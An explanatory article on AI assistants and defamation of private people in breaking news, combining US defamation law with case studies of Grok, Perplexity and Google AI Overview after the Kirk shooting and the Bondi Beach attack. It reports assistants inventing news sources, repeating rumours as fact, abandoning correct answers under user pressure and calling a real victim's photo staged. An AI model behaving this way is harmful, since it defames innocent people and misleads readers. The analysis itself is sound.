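# How AI assistants should handle damaging claims about private people in unfolding news

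## Who counts as a private person, and how an assistant comes to accuse one

AI assistants include chatbots that talk with one user at a time, bots that reply in public on social networks, and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results. People ask all of them about the news, and after a shooting, a disaster or a scandal, one of the first questions is who did it. Assistants have sometimes named an innocent person. The harm is hardest to undo when that person is a private person, meaning someone who holds no public office, is not famous, and has not sought a part in a public controversy. The risk of naming the wrong person is highest in unfolding news, when neither officials nor reliable reporters have established basic facts such as who was involved.

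Suppose someone attacks shoppers at a street market on a Saturday morning. An hour later, the police have confirmed two deaths and one arrest but have not named anyone. A woman who lives nearby gives an assistant the full name of the man next door and asks whether he did it. She suspects him because he drives a white van, a video from the market shows a white van, and three people in a local group have written his name under the video. He is a bookkeeper, and he spent the morning at his desk. A good answer would be that the police have arrested someone without saying whom, and that nothing reliable connects her neighbour with the attack. Refusing to discuss the attack at all would withhold information the police have already released, while answering yes would be making a damaging claim, a factual statement that would seriously lower a person's reputation if people believed it.

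### Where the answer comes from, and who sees it

An assistant can draw on two kinds of material. One is model memory, which is what a model can state from its training alone. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a model predicts the next word from patterns it learned in training, and that where it lacks reliable information it fills the gap, sometimes with invented facts or sources. Training ended before the attack on the market, so model memory contains nothing about the attack, and it may contain nothing about the bookkeeper either.

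With retrieval, the assistant fetches current pages or posts and writes its answer from them, so it may be able to report what the police said twenty minutes ago. But it also retrieves the three posts, and its answer then depends on how much weight it gives each source. An assistant can also misreport good documents. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) cites a Stanford University study in which specialised legal tools, working from a database of documents, still produced false output almost 20 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often assistants defame people, but those tools worked from a collection somebody had chosen, whereas much of the material available an hour after an attack is guesswork.

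The harm also depends on the audience. A chatbot's answer to the woman next door reaches one reader, while the same words from a bot on a social network may reach thousands. They also become a post, which another assistant can later retrieve and treat as a source. The private answer can still do harm, because its one reader lives next door to the man. Other people in the street may ask the same question and get the same reply, and he can't see any of it. If a false reply is public, someone who knows better can at least correct it.

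### Four routes to a false accusation

The simplest way for an assistant to accuse a private person is by repeating a rumour it has retrieved, often in calmer and more confident prose than the people who started it used. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, rumours named Michael Mallinson, who had nothing to do with the shooting.

An assistant can also invent an accusation with no rumour behind it. When the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about people in the news in March 2023, it reported a guilty plea to fraud that had never happened and supported it with a made-up quotation from Reuters, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but questions that presuppose guilt still deserve attention. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives the example of a user who asks which crimes a certain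 professor has been convicted of and may get a fabricated list in return.

An assistant can make a false accusation by combining true facts about different people. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because a Bing search summary had merged his career with the criminal record of a man whose name differs from his by a letter or two. As Quinn Emanuel point out, the word "however" made the summary false by joining two accurate biographies as if they described the same man. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so it may never produce a published ruling on the point. An assistant can also confuse roles, and name as the culprit a reporter, witness or victim who appears on the same pages as the crime, as Microsoft's Copilot falsely did with the German court reporter Martin Bernklau.

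In the last route, a user uploads a still from a bystander's video and asks who the man is, and the assistant names somebody who looks like him.

A defence against one of these can fail to prevent the others, or make them worse. Retrieval reduces invention by giving the assistant material to write from, but it also brings in rumours. A rule against repeating unconfirmed posts would not have helped Battle, since no post had accused him of anything.

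### What makes a statement defamatory

Most of the vocabulary for judging such answers comes from defamation law. The Digital Media Law Project defines defamation as a legal claim over injury to reputation caused by a false statement of fact. It covers libel, which is written, and slander, which is spoken. In the United States, defamation is a matter of state law, so the details vary, but courts rely on a common summary called the Restatement of Torts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes it. Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces the relevant sections of the second edition. Those sections and later explanations together give five elements of defamation.

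Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the two scholars now drafting the third edition, explains in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that the statement must be verifiable and materially false, which excludes opinion. "He carried out the attack" easily qualifies if it is false. The statement must also concern an identifiable person, as it does when the user has typed a full name. Someone must publish it to a third party, but a single reader other than the person accused is enough. On Quinn Emanuel's reading, one answer to one user may therefore count, provided that the law treats the company behind the assistant as the speaker. The publisher must be at fault, and the statement must cause harm, although the law has traditionally presumed harm for some kinds of statement.

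Defamation law's requirements of fault and publication are hard to apply to a machine. Robert Post, Lidsky's fellow drafter, says in the same interview that nobody can publish a defamation without knowing the content of what they pass on. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so a developer can argue that it published nothing. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, disagrees. He argues that the tort requires culpability and publication but has never required the defendant to write the words, and that designing a machine carelessly can be as culpable as typing carelessly. One precedent he cites involves a Georgia telephone company that had to answer for a misprinted slogan in its directory. On his view, a developer is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of the falsehood, had a chance to correct it and went on publishing.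 Dickinson's account better explains why an injured person should have a remedy at all, but it is not settled how courts will treat text that no human reviewed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* will carry weight on this question. The institute's members approved its defamation chapter, which includes sections on publication and fault, at their 2026 annual meeting.

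### Private people and public figures

In American defamation law, how much fault a person must prove depends on who that person is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official could win only by showing actual malice. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. Later decisions extended the requirement to public figures. The Court addressed what standard should apply to everyone else in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974).

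Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer. After a policeman shot and killed a young man, the family hired Gertz to bring a civil suit. He took no part in the criminal case and did not discuss it with the press. In 1969 a magazine that published the views of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely portrayed him as the architect of a plot to frame the officer and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor had made no effort to check. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge overturned the award, reasoning that the article dealt with a public issue and Gertz had not proved actual malice.

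The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that private people have fewer ways to reply publicly, so a falsehood hurts them more. It gave more weight to the fact that they never chose the risk. Politicians accept scrutiny by running for office, and most public figures have pushed themselves to the front of some controversy, but private people have given up none of their interest in a good name. States could therefore let private people win by proving less than public figures must, as long as they did not impose liability without any fault. In most states the minimum is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A private person who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, including humiliation and mental anguish, but not punitive damages.

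For unfolding news, the most important part of *Gertz* is the Court's rejection of a view some justices had taken three years earlier. They wanted the actual malice standard to apply to every report on a matter of public interest, whoever the report was about. Under that rule, the bookkeeper would have almost no protection, because an attack on a market is plainly a matter of public interest. Under *Gertz*, he still counts as a private person even when the report is about such an attack.

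The Court acknowledged that fear of punishment for honest mistakes makes publishers timid, and it accepted that the law must protect some falsehood "in order to protect speech that matters". Justice White, dissenting, thought this conceded too much to publishers, who are never obliged to print a falsehood. The same disagreement arises in designing assistants, because every added caution about names risks withholding a true and useful answer.

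In August 2026, an Alabama jury awarded the former college basketball player Kai Spears $9.25 million because *The New York Times* had wrongly placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026). The newspaper had relied on one anonymous source and corrected the story within days. Kennedy writes in *Times v. Sullivan*, a page of his blog on the news business, that $7.5 million of the award is punitive damages, which he expects the newspaper to appeal. The *Sullivan* framework looks stable for now, since the Supreme Court declined to reconsider it in June 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*.

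### Repeating what others say

An assistant that has found the three posts might write, more carefully, "Social media users say that he was the attacker." That is true, but in American law it is often no defence. Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a libel is liable as if they had been the first to publish it. Volokh sets out the rule and its limits in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* Expressing doubt about the allegation may not be a defence either. In a 1985 Rhode Island case, a newspaper had reported a rumour about a local developer while remarking that some residents were stretching the facts, and the court held that the report could still be defamatory. The person suing must still prove fault, so someone who repeats a story after reasonable checks is usually not liable.

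There are exceptions, but they apply to assistants unevenly. A fair and accurate report of a court hearing or an official document is privileged, even if the allegation in it later proves false. That would cover an assistant that accurately summarised a criminal charge. Some courts also protect neutral reports of serious charges that a prominent, responsible organisation makes against a public figure, but most courts that have considered this privilege have rejected it, and three strangers in a local group would hardly qualify. A further privilege protects people who pass on a rumour in private, and present it as a rumour, where their relationship and the interests at stake make it reasonable. For example, a mother may warn her daughter about a fiancé. The woman next door has an interest in her own safety, so a private and heavily qualified answer to her has some claim to this protection,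 while a bot's reply in front of thousands of strangers has very little.

Under Section 230, a federal statute, no online service counts as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Courts have applied it even to people who chose to forward a defamatory email. An assistant that displays a post word for word resembles those people, but one that writes its own sentence from several posts looks more like an author. Quinn Emanuel call it unsettled whether Section 230 applies.

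### Why private people are more exposed

The U.S. Supreme Court was thinking of newspapers when it described private people as more vulnerable. With assistants, they are also more vulnerable because there is less accurate information about them to outweigh a false claim. A senator has thousands of accurate pages about her, so even if one post is false, training and retrieval both make the assistant's answer more likely to match the record. The bookkeeper may have only a staff page and a result from a charity run. On the morning of the attack, the three posts are most of what a search for his name returns. Models are also more likely to invent rare facts than common ones because of how developers train them.

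The bookkeeper also has few good ways to reply. A senator has a press office and reporters who return calls, but the bookkeeper may not learn what an assistant told his neighbour until she stops greeting him. The Court conceded in a footnote that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie," so even a reply that people hear may not undo the harm.

A person's private status can change. Under *Gertz*, it depends on the person's part in the particular controversy, and someone who steps forward to influence the outcome can become a limited-purpose public figure, public only for that controversy. In unfolding news this can happen within hours. If a witness gives a string of interviews demanding that the police chief resign, by evening it is reasonable to discuss what she said and whether it was accurate, but not her divorce. An accusation alone does not make someone a public figure. The Court thought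 that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare", and in 1976 it held that a wealthy heir's wife remained private because she had not thrust herself into any controversy to affect its outcome. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper should remain private if he tells a television crew that he was at work, since contradicting the lie is the first remedy the Court expected a victim to use.

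It can be hard to tell whether someone is a private person even with plenty of time, and an assistant faces the question while the police are still at the market. The trial judge considered Gertz a private person, the appeals court doubted it, and the Supreme Court settled the point five years after the article came out.

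## Michael Mallinson and the Charlie Kirk shooting, September 2025

Michael Mallinson was clearly a private person. In September 2025 he was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto who volunteered for people with a chronic form of arthritis. On the afternoon of 10 September, social media users began falsely accusing him of killing the American activist Charlie Kirk in Utah. Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeated the accusation. It replies publicly on the social network X when users call on it.

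### Two days without a named suspect

Kirk, who had co-founded the conservative student group Turning Point USA, was taking questions in front of about 3,000 people at Utah Valley University when someone shot him from a rooftop at 12:23 p.m. on Wednesday 10 September. Officials did not name the man they now accuse until Friday morning. Central Florida Public Media's timeline *33 hours* (2025) and AP's *A timeline of Charlie Kirk’s assassination and the arrest of a suspect* show that officials repeatedly contradicted each other before then.

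Police detained a man right after the shot, and videos of officers taking him away spread on X. At about 12:47 p.m., the university sent an alert that a suspect was in custody. At 2:45, the local mayor said the shooter was still at large. At a news conference listed for 4 p.m., the governor said a "person of interest" was in custody, and at 4:21 the director of the FBI posted that "the subject" was in custody. At 4:30, according to AP, officials said they were holding nobody. At 5:59, the FBI director posted that investigators had released the man. By the end of the day, the Utah Department of Public Safety's *Updates on Charlie Kirk Shooting at UVU* (2025) gave the fullest account: police had detained two men, one after the other, and released both, and neither had any known tie to the shooting.

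The rumour about Mallinson began with footage of the first man detained, who was elderly and bald and wore glasses. Mallinson looked similar in a photograph on an old Twitter account, which he thought he had deleted. According to CBC News' *'I feel violated'*, an account posing as a Fox station in Reno, Nevada, posted this photograph beside a picture of the detained man. The New York Times looked into the account and interviewed Mallinson that Wednesday, in an article The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025). The account had no connection with the real station and apparently existed to draw readers and advertising money to its own website. Until late 2024 it had used another name and posted only in Spanish.

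Other users repeated the story and credited it to "Fox". They also repeated the false claim that Mallinson was a registered Democrat from Utah, a state he had never visited. His daughter called to warn him at about 6 p.m. If that was Toronto time, as seems likely, it was 4 p.m. in Utah, and the rumour was already spreading while officials still disagreed about whether they were holding anyone.

On Thursday morning investigators said the gunman appeared to be "of college age", and the FBI released photographs of him. Tyler Robinson, 22, was in custody by about 10 that night. Officials announced his name at 8:05 on Friday morning, according to AP. Robinson has pleaded not guilty, and on 1 September 2026 a judge found enough evidence to try him for murder (Putterman, 2026, *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later*).

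### What Grok answered

Grok gave different users different replies about Mallinson. Super Punch's blog post *Grok says that videos of Charlie Kirk being shot are memes* (2025) records one of the more careful replies, which correctly stated that officials had not named the person in custody. But it still repeated Mallinson's name and the false party label, attributing them to "some social media and outlets" and calling this "unverified and disputed". The Times found another reply that flatly stated he had been "apprehended at the scene". Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025) describes replies that cited unspecified "reports" that he was in custody.

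NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, quotes a reply from Grok in *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). When users asked whether the rumour was true, Grok replied that Mallinson was the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported that, and the Times's article about him cleared him.

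Invented sourcing of this kind does more damage than repeating the rumour alone. Someone who reads only that a man did it can still look for the source, trace the claim to an unfamiliar account and discount it. Grok's reply falsely attributed the claim to major news outlets, which made it persuasive. CNN and Fox News have very different audiences, so a reader who distrusts one may trust the other, and agreement between them looks like independent confirmation. The attribution is also tedious to disprove, because a doubtful reader would have to search three news sites for an article that doesn't exist, on a day when their live pages changed by the minute, and might just assume they had missed it.

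Readers may also trust the assistant too much. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for socially responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online. Some people then use its answers as evidence. NewsGuard found pro-Kremlin sources citing a Google AI summary to support a baseless claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies.

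Part of Grok's false attribution can be traced to users who were already crediting "Fox", but nothing comparable explains the attribution to CNN or the Times. Eugene Volokh's experiment in 2023 had produced a made-up Reuters quotation. Grok, however, could retrieve current posts from X, which supplied the rumour, and it still invented sources.

### How far the claim travelled

CBS News identified 10 Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before officials released Robinson's name, but did not say whether all ten named Mallinson. In their PolitiFact article *Fact-checking false claims about shooter’s identity in Charlie Kirk shooting*, Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025) found that one X post accusing Mallinson and crediting Fox News had more than 992,000 views. The Times found another with nearly 3 million.

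The two large view counts belong to posts that accused Mallinson directly, not to Grok's replies, so these figures can't be added together to give Grok's audience. A view also shows only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. The ten posts are better evidence about the assistant, but CBS News gives no view counts for them and no number of correct replies to compare them with, so they can't show how often Grok got the answer wrong. Ten is probably an undercount, because a search of X would not find replies in private chats with Grok, and Futurism, a technology news site, reported the day after the shooting that Grok's posts about Mallinson seemed to have disappeared.

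No one can say how many people believed the rumour because of Grok. It began with the fake station and might well have reached Mallinson's family without an assistant's help. But the people who asked Grok whether it was true were at least checking, and a correct reply could have kept some of them from believing it or passing it on.

### What happened to Mallinson, and how Grok corrected itself

Mallinson was asleep after a shopping trip when his daughter rang and shouted at him to delete his social media accounts. He told The Canadian Press that he did not understand why until he searched for his name (CHCH, *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk*). Strangers were sending him abuse, and one called him a "savage". His daughter also received hateful messages, and his wife was distressed.

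Mallinson deleted his accounts to escape the abuse. They had been his easiest way to reply, and to reach friends around the world whom he had met as volunteer president of a patients' association. The Supreme Court in *Gertz* expected the victim of a falsehood to begin by contradicting it, but without his accounts Mallinson had to explain himself to friends and relatives one at a time, and otherwise depended on reporters to publish his denial.

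A day later, Mallinson's face was still appearing beside the accusation. He had told the police about it, and in AFP's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks false accusations, victims fear retaliation* (2025) he worried about the longer term: "That stuff stays on social media forever." A 29-year-old woman in Washington state, whom other posts had falsely accused of the shooting, told AFP she had received threats. According to TheBlaze, Utah's public safety commissioner said the two men police had released had also faced threats.

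Grok eventually posted a reply admitting that it had identified the wrong person. CBS News does not say when, but reports that posts with the wrong man's name and face were already circulating by then. Reuters, in an article dated 12 September, also found later Grok posts describing Mallinson as "falsely accused". People who had read the earlier replies, or seen screenshots of them, had no particular reason to come back and see these corrections. Deleting a false reply does not inform its readers that it was false.

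Corrections can also leave part of a falsehood uncorrected. The AI Incident Database's *Multiple Generative AI Systems Reportedly Amplify False Information*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, records that assistants wrongly identified Mallinson as the suspect, but calls him a "Utah Democrat". The database also holds a copy of NewsGuard's report, which describes a false rumour about "a Utah-based Democrat" of that name. A hurried reader could easily think that only the accusation was false. A correction is safer if it omits such details or says plainly that they are also false.

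### Other assistants in the same two days

Reporters also found that the X bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company, denied that the killing had happened. It described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a genuine White House statement on Kirk's death was fabricated. Grok made similar errors. Perplexity told CBS News that it never claims to be 100 percent accurate and that the bot lacked its latest improvements. The company has since removed the bot from X.

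Google's AI Overview did accuse an innocent person. When CBS News searched late on Thursday evening for the name of the last person to ask Kirk a question, the summary falsely identified that person as the one the FBI was looking for. The error was gone by Friday morning. The system seems to have confused a bystander with the suspect. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context, and that the vast majority of queries on the subject returned accurate answers. That may be true, but a search for this person's name still returned a false accusation.

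### Earlier and later cases

Grok had made a similar mistake fourteen months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) reports that after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, a Grok news summary on X named the wrong man as the attacker. Authorities later gave a different name. Grok wrote these summaries from users' posts, a method Musk had described a few weeks earlier as adding up the input of millions of people. That can work when people observe events independently, but in the first hours after a shooting many people copy one another, so a thousand posts may repeat a single guess. A line below each summary warned that Grok could make mistakes, but readers could not tell from it which part was wrong.

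Someone asked ChatGPT about the attack two days later, when the question was easier to answer. ChatGPT summarised the attack, linked to PolitiFact and added that it was not a real-time news product.

In the second case, Grok had the right man but made up details about his past. A gunman killed two firefighters in Idaho on 29 June 2025, and police found the suspect dead at the scene. Tuquero (2025), in *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, traced viral claims about a previous assault case and a no-contact order to a Grok answer. Local authorities had no criminal record for him, and PolitiFact found no court case or order to support the claims. One post that repeated them had 1.8 million views. That count is better evidence of an assistant's reach than the view counts in the Mallinson case, because here the falsehood seems to have started with Grok. In the later Mallinson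 replies, Grok made both kinds of mistake, taking the name from a rumour and inventing the evidence for it.

The errors continued after September 2025. *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (The Sydney Morning Herald, 2025) reports that Grok misidentified the man who disarmed an attacker at Bondi Beach that December. In January 2026 a masked officer of the US immigration agency ICE shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and users asked Grok to "unmask" him from video. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting*, Grok appears to have generated a face in response. The face spread with a name, and at least two unconnected men with that name came under attack online. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so the evidence links Grok only to the picture. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, also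 found that the images were fake and the accusation false.

There had also been a warning of this during the search for Kirk's killer. Grok generated "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs, and a Utah sheriff's office reposted one before noting that it distorted the man's face and clothes.

X did not answer questions from CBS News, NewsGuard or the Times about the Kirk errors, and xAI did not immediately answer Reuters. The four outlets' reports do not mention any change to Grok. If xAI did change Grok that autumn, users could still get an invented face from it four months later.

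### What a correct answer could have said

An assistant could have answered well without solving the crime. On the first day, Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories noted in *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match Image of Charlie Kirk Shooting* (2025) that authorities had not identified anyone, that a LinkedIn profile with the same name and a similar picture placed the man in Toronto, and that the detained man had a dimple in his chin which Mallinson lacked. An assistant with retrieval could have made at least the first of these checks, which was enough to rule out confirming the rumour.

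Suppose a user had asked at each stage whether Michael Mallinson was the shooter. These answers use only what was public by then.

| Utah time | What had become public | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, until 5:59 p.m. | Officials contradict each other about whether they are holding anyone | "Officials have not named a suspect, and their statements conflict on whether anyone is in custody. I can find no reliable report connecting him with the shooting." |
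| By the end of Wednesday | Police have released and identified both detained men; Schenk has published his check | "There is no evidence that he was. Police detained two other men and released them both, and the search for the shooter continues. A fact-checker traced him to Toronto." |
| Thursday, once the Times interview is out | Mallinson has spoken; investigators are looking for someone of college age | "No, the accusation is false. He is a 77-year-old man who was in Toronto at the time. Officials have not named a suspect." |
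| Friday, after 8:05 a.m. | Officials have named Robinson | "No, that rumour was false. Police have arrested Tyler Robinson, 22, on suspicion of the killing. He has not been tried." |

The first answer is less satisfying than the third, but nobody relying on public information could responsibly have said more on Wednesday afternoon. Some of Grok's replies came close to that first answer. If the user had asked only who shot Kirk, the same facts would have been enough, and the answer should not have named Mallinson.

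## The Bondi Beach attack, December 2025: false claims about a victim and a rescuer

On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen fired on a Hanukkah celebration beside Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and wounding dozens more. Police shot dead one alleged attacker, a 50-year-old man, and wounded the other, his 24-year-old son. Police allege that Islamic State inspired the pair.

After the Bondi Beach attack, Grok generated false claims about two men whom the attackers had wounded. Three months earlier, its output on X had falsely identified Michael Mallinson as a killer. One of the wounded men, a lawyer named Arsen Ostrovsky, gave a television interview at the scene with blood on his face and a bandage around his head. The other, a shopkeeper named Ahmed al Ahmed, had run from behind a parked car and wrestled a gun from one of the attackers.

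### Real footage dismissed, and a rescuer misidentified

Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* reports that Al Ahmed disarmed the gunman at about 6:45 p.m. and that video of it was circulating on X about an hour later. One user showed Grok the video and asked who the brave man was and what country he came from. Grok replied that this was probably an old video of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park and that it might be staged, according to Boufous (2025), *How Grok and Social Media Fueled Misinformation After the Bondi Beach Attack*. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reproduces another version of the reply, in which a branch also fell on a parked car. Grok added that its searches had found no verified location or date, but that is normal for a new video and gave Grok little reason to call it old. Silk (2025), in *Misinformation exploits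 confusion, grief after Bondi attack*, reports that X users later attached a note to the palm tree answer calling it misleading.

Grok also misidentified al Ahmed in a photograph of him injured. It told one user that he was an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage, and named a different hostage to another user. It claimed that the man's family, The Times of Israel and CNN had confirmed one of these answers, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* (2025). When a user asked about footage of another scene from the attack, Grok said it showed Cyclone Alfred, a storm from earlier that year. It admitted the mistake only after a user pressed it to look again, according to *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an AFP report in The Star.

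Wrongly identifying a man as a former hostage does not damage his reputation, but the mistake made a genuine photograph look recycled. The suggestion that the rescue might be staged was worse, because it implied that al Ahmed had taken part in a hoax. He was in hospital with gunshot wounds and could not respond.

### The invented Edward Crabtree

Grok also credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", a man who does not exist. The name came from an article on a website called The Daily. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, found that someone had registered the site on the day of the attack. Its address imitated that of The Daily Aus, a real news outlet for young Australians. The article contained an invented "exclusive" interview with Crabtree, described as a 43-year-old IT professional speaking from his hospital bed, and an invented quotation from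 the prime minister.

The article had obvious faults. It placed the attack at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, but police put the start at 6:40 p.m. on Sunday. The reporter's photograph changed whenever a visitor reloaded the page. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found only one other working article on the site. Nobody has publicly established who made the site. Some reports place it in Iceland, but the Icelandic address belongs to a privacy service that hides website owners, so the owner could be anywhere.

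Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) gives the clearest timeline. The false article naming Crabtree as the rescuer was on X by 9:46 p.m., and Grok's first known answer about him came at 12:25 a.m. The AI Incident Database's title, *Grok AI Reportedly Generated Fabricated Civilian Hero Identity During Bondi Beach Shooting*, is misleading because Grok repeated an identity that someone else had already made up.

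The truth was also available by 12:25 a.m. Indicator reports that the television network 7News had named al Ahmed by about 11 p.m., and that experts had already called the site a fake. Startup Daily reports that Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, published a detailed debunking at 12:20 a.m. The two accounts differ on when the first warning appeared, but both place it before Grok's answer.

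### How a new page becomes a confident answer

xAI has not explained what went wrong, and Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that much of Grok's design is not public. But the way retrieval generally works can account for most of what users saw.

1. A user asks about the invented name. Under a popular post praising al Ahmed, one user wrote that the rescuer was really Crabtree, and then asked Grok who Edward Crabtree was.
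2. The assistant searches for those words. An accurate report about al Ahmed doesn't contain the name "Crabtree", so the search may miss it. Most of what it does find is the fake article, screenshots of it and posts by people who believed it.
3. These results appear to agree with each other, although they all come from one page.
4. The model writes its answer from the results. The fake article supplies an age, a job and a complete story, while honest reports still have gaps, so the fake seems to answer the question best.
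5. The answer leaves out where the story came from. Startup Daily found that Grok never linked to its sources and rarely named them, so a reader could not tell that the claim depended on a site a few hours old.
6. The answer is now a post on X, where a later search can find it.

An event can have plenty of accurate coverage and still have almost no pages that address a particular lie about it. A debunking does contain the invented name, but the model has to interpret it correctly. In one thread, Grok first named al Ahmed correctly. A user then insisted it was Crabtree and accused the broadcaster ABC of pushing an agenda, and Grok changed its answer, citing The Daily Aus and "corrections on X" by the investor Bill Ackman. The Daily Aus had no connection with the fake site. The Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) quotes Ackman's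 post, which called the reports about Crabtree false. Grok may have picked up the name from the post but not the statement that the reports were false.

An assistant can also get false reports from users rather than from its own search. In a thread that Information Age describes, Grok again gave the right name at first. After someone gave it the contents of the fake article, it repeated the invented story, including a hospital visit from the prime minister and a death toll of four.

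An assistant could have caught this by comparing the article with the police statement, which gave a different day for the attack. Smaller discrepancies would have been a poor test, because reputable outlets disagreed about whether al Ahmed was 43 or 44 and whether he sold fruit or tobacco. The site's age is a better clue. A website that appears on the day of an attack with an exclusive hospital interview deserves very little weight until somebody else confirms the story, even though some new websites are genuine. A sound answer at 12:25 a.m. would have been that 7News had named the rescuer as Ahmed al Ahmed, and that the name Crabtree seemed to come from a single website created that day.

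Making such a site takes little effort. The Startup Daily article reports that its author needed five minutes to set up a commercial chatbot that could pick a news event, write a contradictory account of it and build a website around the result.

### The claim that a victim was acting

After the Bondi attack, conspiracy theorists falsely called Ostrovsky a "crisis actor", their term for someone who pretends to be a victim. *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* (Wise, 2025) reports that someone asked Grok, "Does this image appear staged?" about a real photograph of Ostrovsky covered in blood. Grok reportedly answered that it did appear "staged or fake". The People's Voice, a website that regularly publishes misinformation, then used this answer as evidence that the whole attack was a hoax.

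The claim is damaging even though it doesn't accuse Ostrovsky of violence. If it were true, he would have lied to the police, his doctors and the public, and helped to deceive people about the murder of 15 others. It is also a factual claim that hospital records could disprove. Ostrovsky is less clearly a private person than Mallinson, since he is a human rights lawyer and chose to speak on television. But telling a reporter what happened to him doesn't mean he invited a controversy over whether he was wounded.

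Besides calling a genuine picture of Ostrovsky's wound fake, Grok treated a fabricated picture as real. Someone had used Google's image generator to make a picture of a make-up artist painting blood on a smiling man who looked like Ostrovsky. One copy drew more than 41,000 likes on X, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025), and Grok described the picture to users as "consistent with a real photo". Both errors supported the false claim that Ostrovsky's wound was make-up.

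Other assistants failed too. Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* describes tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all judged the fabricated picture real. ChatGPT and Claude described a film or television set and did not accuse Ostrovsky by name, but a user who had seen the picture shared as proof against him would have taken "real" as confirmation. Gizmodo ran too few tests to establish an error rate, and the models it tested are now a year old.

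### Why assistants get photographs wrong

A photograph can't show whether a wound is real, because real blood and good stage blood may look the same. The useful evidence lies outside the picture, and in this case it included the television interview and a later photograph of Ostrovsky in hospital with a dressing on his head. An assistant that only inspects the image is guessing, and a user who asks "does this appear staged?" suggests which guess they expect. If the assistant also searches X, it will find posts by people who already believe the hoax.

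The word "fake" adds to the confusion because it can mean that software made the picture or that a camera recorded people pretending. Grok's phrase "staged or fake" combined the two meanings. Only the second meaning is an accusation against the person in the picture.

Models can also give convincing reasons for a wrong verdict. ChatGPT cited "natural human anatomy" in a picture where the make-up artist seemed to have an extra finger. Asking a second tool might not have helped. Of the free AI detectors that Gizmodo tried, one put the chance that AI had made the picture at 9 percent, and another rated it as real with 99.4 percent confidence.

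Gizmodo and Full Fact both found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add and its Gemini assistant could detect, in the fabricated picture. The watermark shows that someone made or edited an image with Google's AI, but its absence doesn't show that an image is authentic, since other companies' tools don't add it. An assistant that could read the watermark might have answered: "This picture was made or altered with Google's AI. The man it imitates was wounded in the attack, and I can find no evidence that he faked his injuries." Without the watermark, it could still have given the second sentence and said that it couldn't tell how the picture was made.

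### Corrections and relapses

Grok's answers about the rescuer changed several times overnight. For roughly an hour after 12:25 a.m., it told several people that Crabtree was the hero. It then began to mention both names and later called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news" from a newly created website. At about 4 a.m. it was again presenting the story as true. Grok also brought up Crabtree with someone asking about a children's book. When Information Age later asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok correctly named al Ahmed and explained where the false name had come from.

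The relapses suggest that Grok wrote each reply largely afresh, so a correction in one thread did not carry over to the next. Some users had helped to correct it by objecting repeatedly, but others had introduced the error in the same way. An assistant that gives in to persistence will reach the truth only if the most persistent user happens to be right. It should instead check whether an objection contains new evidence, which the user who complained about ABC had not offered.

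AFP, Information Age and The Sydney Morning Herald asked xAI for comment and received the same automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies." The reply didn't address the errors or describe a fix, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI changed the system or better pages became easier to find.

According to the Startup Daily article, Grok's false answers had not spread particularly far, and most people were using them to support what they already believed. That seems plausible for the Crabtree story. It is less reassuring in Ostrovsky's case, because The People's Voice presented one Grok answer to its own readers.

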